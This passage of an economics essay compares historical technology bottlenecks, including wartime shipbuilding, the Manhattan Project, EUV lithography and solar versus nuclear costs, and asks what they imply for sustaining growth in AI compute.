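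The wider claim that ideas are getting harder to find is more disputed. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 years of patents by American firms and found that firms were producing more patents for a given amount of research. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity held fairly steady, but the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain declined. This is not conclusive, because a patent can represent a large idea or a tiny one. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. In support of the original claim, the blog Nintil cites a follow-up study by Böing and Hünermund that extended the method beyond the United States. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better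 at finding them, so growth depends on which effect is stronger.

None of these criticisms refutes the figures for chips, where more research did keep the trend going. However, transistors stopped getting cheaper while they were still shrinking, in 2011 according to estimates Constantin cites. More recent gains in AI chips' performance per dollar have therefore had to come largely from better designs and from using numbers with fewer bits.

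### Ships and bombs in wartime

Money and state priority can shorten delays considerably, as they did in American shipbuilding during the Second World War. Shipyards built 2,710 Liberty ships, a simple type of cargo vessel, between 1941 and 1945. The first took 244 days to build, and later ones took about 42 on average. As a publicity stunt, one yard launched a hull less than five days after starting to assemble it.

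The yards saved time mostly by doing more work in parallel. Crews welded large sections together elsewhere, so only the final assembly occupied the slipway. The ships had old-fashioned piston steam engines because the navy needed the scarce turbines for warships, much as some data centres now use piston engines because gas turbines have sold out. Haste also led some welded hulls to crack in cold water, and a few broke in two.

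The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in about three years, from 1942 to 1945, for about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the type the bomb needed, and nobody knew which method would separate enough of it. The army therefore built plants for three different methods at the same time, along with reactors to make plutonium, an alternative to uranium. If each of four independent routes has a 50% chance of working in time, the chance that at least one will is:

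1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

Trying them one after another might have cost less, but it would have taken years longer.

When copper ran short, the Manhattan Project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to make magnet coils. It also had powers that no AI company has. The army took over land in Tennessee and Washington State and forced thousands of residents to leave, so the work did not have to wait for local consent. Much of the speed came from moving resources out of civilian industry. American manufacturers stopped making cars for the public in 1942, which freed steel, factories and workers.

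The entire Manhattan Project cost about 1% of what the United States produced in 1945. AI companies already spend a similar share of world output every year. If AI projects take longer than the Manhattan Project did, a lack of money is unlikely to be the reason.

### Three decades to develop EUV

EUV lithography is the usual example of a technology that money could not speed up. The Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first images made with EUV light in 1986, but chipmakers did not use it for mass production until 2019. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, and in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to contribute about €1.4 billion to ASML's research.

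The light source caused much of the delay. Early machines produced only a few watts of usable light, while a factory needed about 250 to expose wafers quickly enough to pay for the machine. In 2014, Markov still described EUV sources as short of energy. Engineers also had to develop mirrors, masks and light-sensitive coatings that worked together. Some problems appeared only when they tried the complete machine, so a larger budget could not have fixed them before then.

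But ASML's €6 billion for EUV research comes to about €350 million a year, roughly a thirtieth of the Manhattan Project's yearly spending in today's money. Chipmakers could also wait for EUV, because they could keep using older machines with multiple patterning. EUV's history shows that steady commercial funding did not produce quick results, but it doesn't show what 30 times as much money would have done.

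### Why solar panels got cheaper and nuclear plants often didn't

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% every time total production doubled. Economists call this relationship a learning curve:

C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b)

C(x) is the cost of a unit once total output since production began has reached x, and C(1) is the cost of the first unit. The exponent b gives the learning rate, which is the percentage by which cost falls at each doubling:

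learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Solar panels also have a learning rate of about 20%, which means that b is about 0.32.

| Increase in total output | Cost, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 80% |
| 10-fold | 48% |
| 1,000-fold | 11% |
| 1 million-fold | 1.2% |

In today's money, a solar panel cost about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and well under 50 cents by 2020. Physics limits an ordinary silicon cell to turning about 29% of sunlight into electricity, and efficiency has only about doubled since the 1970s. The cost fell more than 200-fold mostly because of cheaper silicon, thinner cells, less waste and larger factories, so the efficiency limit did little to slow the fall.

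Governments paid for much of the early growth. German electricity customers alone spent roughly €100 billion extra on solar power from panels installed by about 2011. However, the learning curve doesn't prove that these purchases caused the entire fall in price. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, and inventors would have made some of the improvements anyway.

Nuclear power stations became more expensive in the United States as companies built more of them. In the 1970s and 1980s, regulators often changed safety requirements during construction, so crews had to redo finished work. Many stations also had unique designs, so builders could reuse less of their experience. Two reactors finished in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 together cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and were about seven years late. France's costs also rose, even though it used standard designs. South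 Korea repeated a few designs with stable teams, and its reported costs fell.

Unit size probably explains part of the difference between solar and nuclear. A gigawatt of capacity takes about 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels or one large reactor. A panel maker can see the results of a change within weeks, while a reactor builder may wait ten years.

### Other technologies that grew very quickly

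Epoch AI compares the growth in AI training compute with three of the fastest technological expansions in recent history. The last column shows each rate extended over the whole period.

| Technology | Period | Growth per year | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | 1980–1987 | 2-fold | 130-fold |
| Solar capacity | 2001–2010 | 1.5-fold | 38-fold |
| Human genome sequencing | 2008–2015 | 3.3-fold | 4,300-fold |
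| AI training compute | 2010–2024 | 4-fold | 270 million-fold |

AI training compute has grown faster than the other technologies and for longer, but this comparison overstates AI's relative growth. The figures for phones and solar power measure how much equipment people had. Training compute also rises when chips improve or developers run them for longer, and the figure covers the largest projects, not the whole industry. Spending on AI chips grew about 2.2-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, close to the rate for mobile phones.

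All three of the earlier expansions later slowed in percentage terms without having to reach a physical limit. Mobile phone adoption eventually slowed because fewer people were left without a phone. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $10 million in 2007 to under $1,500 in 2015, but took until 2022 to reach about $500. Solar capacity grew only about 1.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, but that was enough to raise it from 40 gigawatts to about 2,000. AI's growth rate could likewise fall while the amount of computing capacity added each year kept rising.

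### What separates the cases

The outcomes seem to depend on whether people wanted the limited quantity for its own sake, whether they had a substitute, and whether they could build many small copies.

| Case | Limited quantity | Goal or means | Main substitute | Small, repeated units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | clock speed | means | more cores | yes | speed stalled, computing power grew |
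| Concorde | airliner speed | goal | none | no | airliners stayed subsonic |
| Fertilizer | mined nitrate | means | nitrogen from air | no | solved in 15 years |
| Moore's law | transistor density | means | new designs | yes | trend held with 18 times the researchers |
| Liberty ships | shipyard time | means | prefabrication | repeated but large | 244 days fell to about 42 |
| Manhattan Project | bomb material | means | several methods | no | solved in three years |
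| EUV | fineness of printing | means | multiple patterning | no | solved in 33 years |
| Nuclear plants | affordable construction | means | coal and gas | no | costs rose in some countries |
| Solar panels | efficiency | means | cheaper manufacturing | yes | costs fell over 99% |

Most of the successes relied on substitutes. Computer users wanted results and didn't care about clock speed, and farmers didn't care where their nitrogen came from. But passengers who wanted to cross the Atlantic in three and a half hours had no substitute for a fast aircraft. This distinction is partly hindsight. If video calls had ended business travel in 1980, historians might now describe speed as only a means of holding meetings.

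Whether a technology is built from small, repeated units predicts its cost better than it predicts whether engineers can make it work. BASF and the Manhattan Project succeeded with a few huge plants. Customers mattered too. Concorde's engineers solved their technical problems, but most airlines didn't think the aircraft was worth its cost.

By these tests, AI looks more like processors than like Concorde. Users want useful answers, and compute is a means of producing them. Developers also have at least partial substitutes for most scarce inputs, though nothing can quickly replace EUV machines for making the finest chip features.

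AI hardware also comes in small, repeated units, with about 350,000 Rubin chips to a gigawatt. Sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has improved 49% a year. If total output grew at the same rate as sales, the learning rate is about 26%, slightly better than for solar panels. The performance figure covers only two years, so the long-run rate could be quite different.

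If experience drives the improvement, flat spending would also slow the gains in performance per dollar, because each doubling of total output would take longer. With a learning rate of 26% and flat spending, the world's stock of compute would grow about 22-fold in ten years if no chips wore out. If performance per dollar instead improved by 49% every year regardless of sales, the stock would grow nearly 100-fold. Over three years the difference is small, with growth of 4.5-fold in the first case and about 5-fold in the second.

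Companies can repeat the designs of data centres and chip factories, as they do with solar panels, but each one is a large project that needs local consent. America's nuclear industry shows that changing rules can make a technology more expensive even as builders gain experience, and the 1973 ban on supersonic flight shows that legal restrictions can last a long time. A national moratorium on data centres could therefore hold AI back for longer than a shortage of turbines.

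### How much nine cases can tell us

These cases overrepresent successes, because people remember the technologies they still use. Suppose 100 technologies met a serious limit and 20 overcame it. If historians remember 15 of the 20 successes and only 8 of the 80 failures, 65% of the remembered cases will be successes, more than three times the true rate of 20%.

EUV succeeded, but chipmakers spent years on lithography with X-rays and with 157-nanometre light before giving up on both. Constantin notes that the finest features made with X-rays are larger than the finest that ultraviolet light can produce. A list of technologies that includes EUV but omits its failed rivals makes persistence look more reliable than it is.

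The record can also be biased in the other direction, because writers like to recall mistaken predictions of disaster and have less reason to recall accurate warnings that stopped companies from wasting money. Crookes's warning, for example, is famous largely because the famine never came. It is hard to know how far these two biases cancel out.

Nine cases would be a small sample even without bias. In seven of them, people eventually got most of what they wanted; the exceptions were supersonic travel and, in some countries, cheap nuclear power. If the cases were independent and chosen at random, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate would run from 40% to 97%. They are not independent, because three concern computer chips and benefited from the same industry's growing sales. Choosing different examples, such as fusion power, would also change the count.

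These cases give little support to any particular date for AI, because the successful solutions took anywhere from about three years to more than thirty. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, developers would need 64 times as much after three years and about a billion times as much after 15. Haber and Bosch finished well before Crookes's deadline of 1931, but a solution that took as long as theirs would come far too late to keep AI on its present trend. The cases are more useful as counterexamples to general claims. Processor clocks show that growth can continue after a fundamental limit stops one route to it, and Concorde shows that a working technology can stop advancing because customers won't pay.
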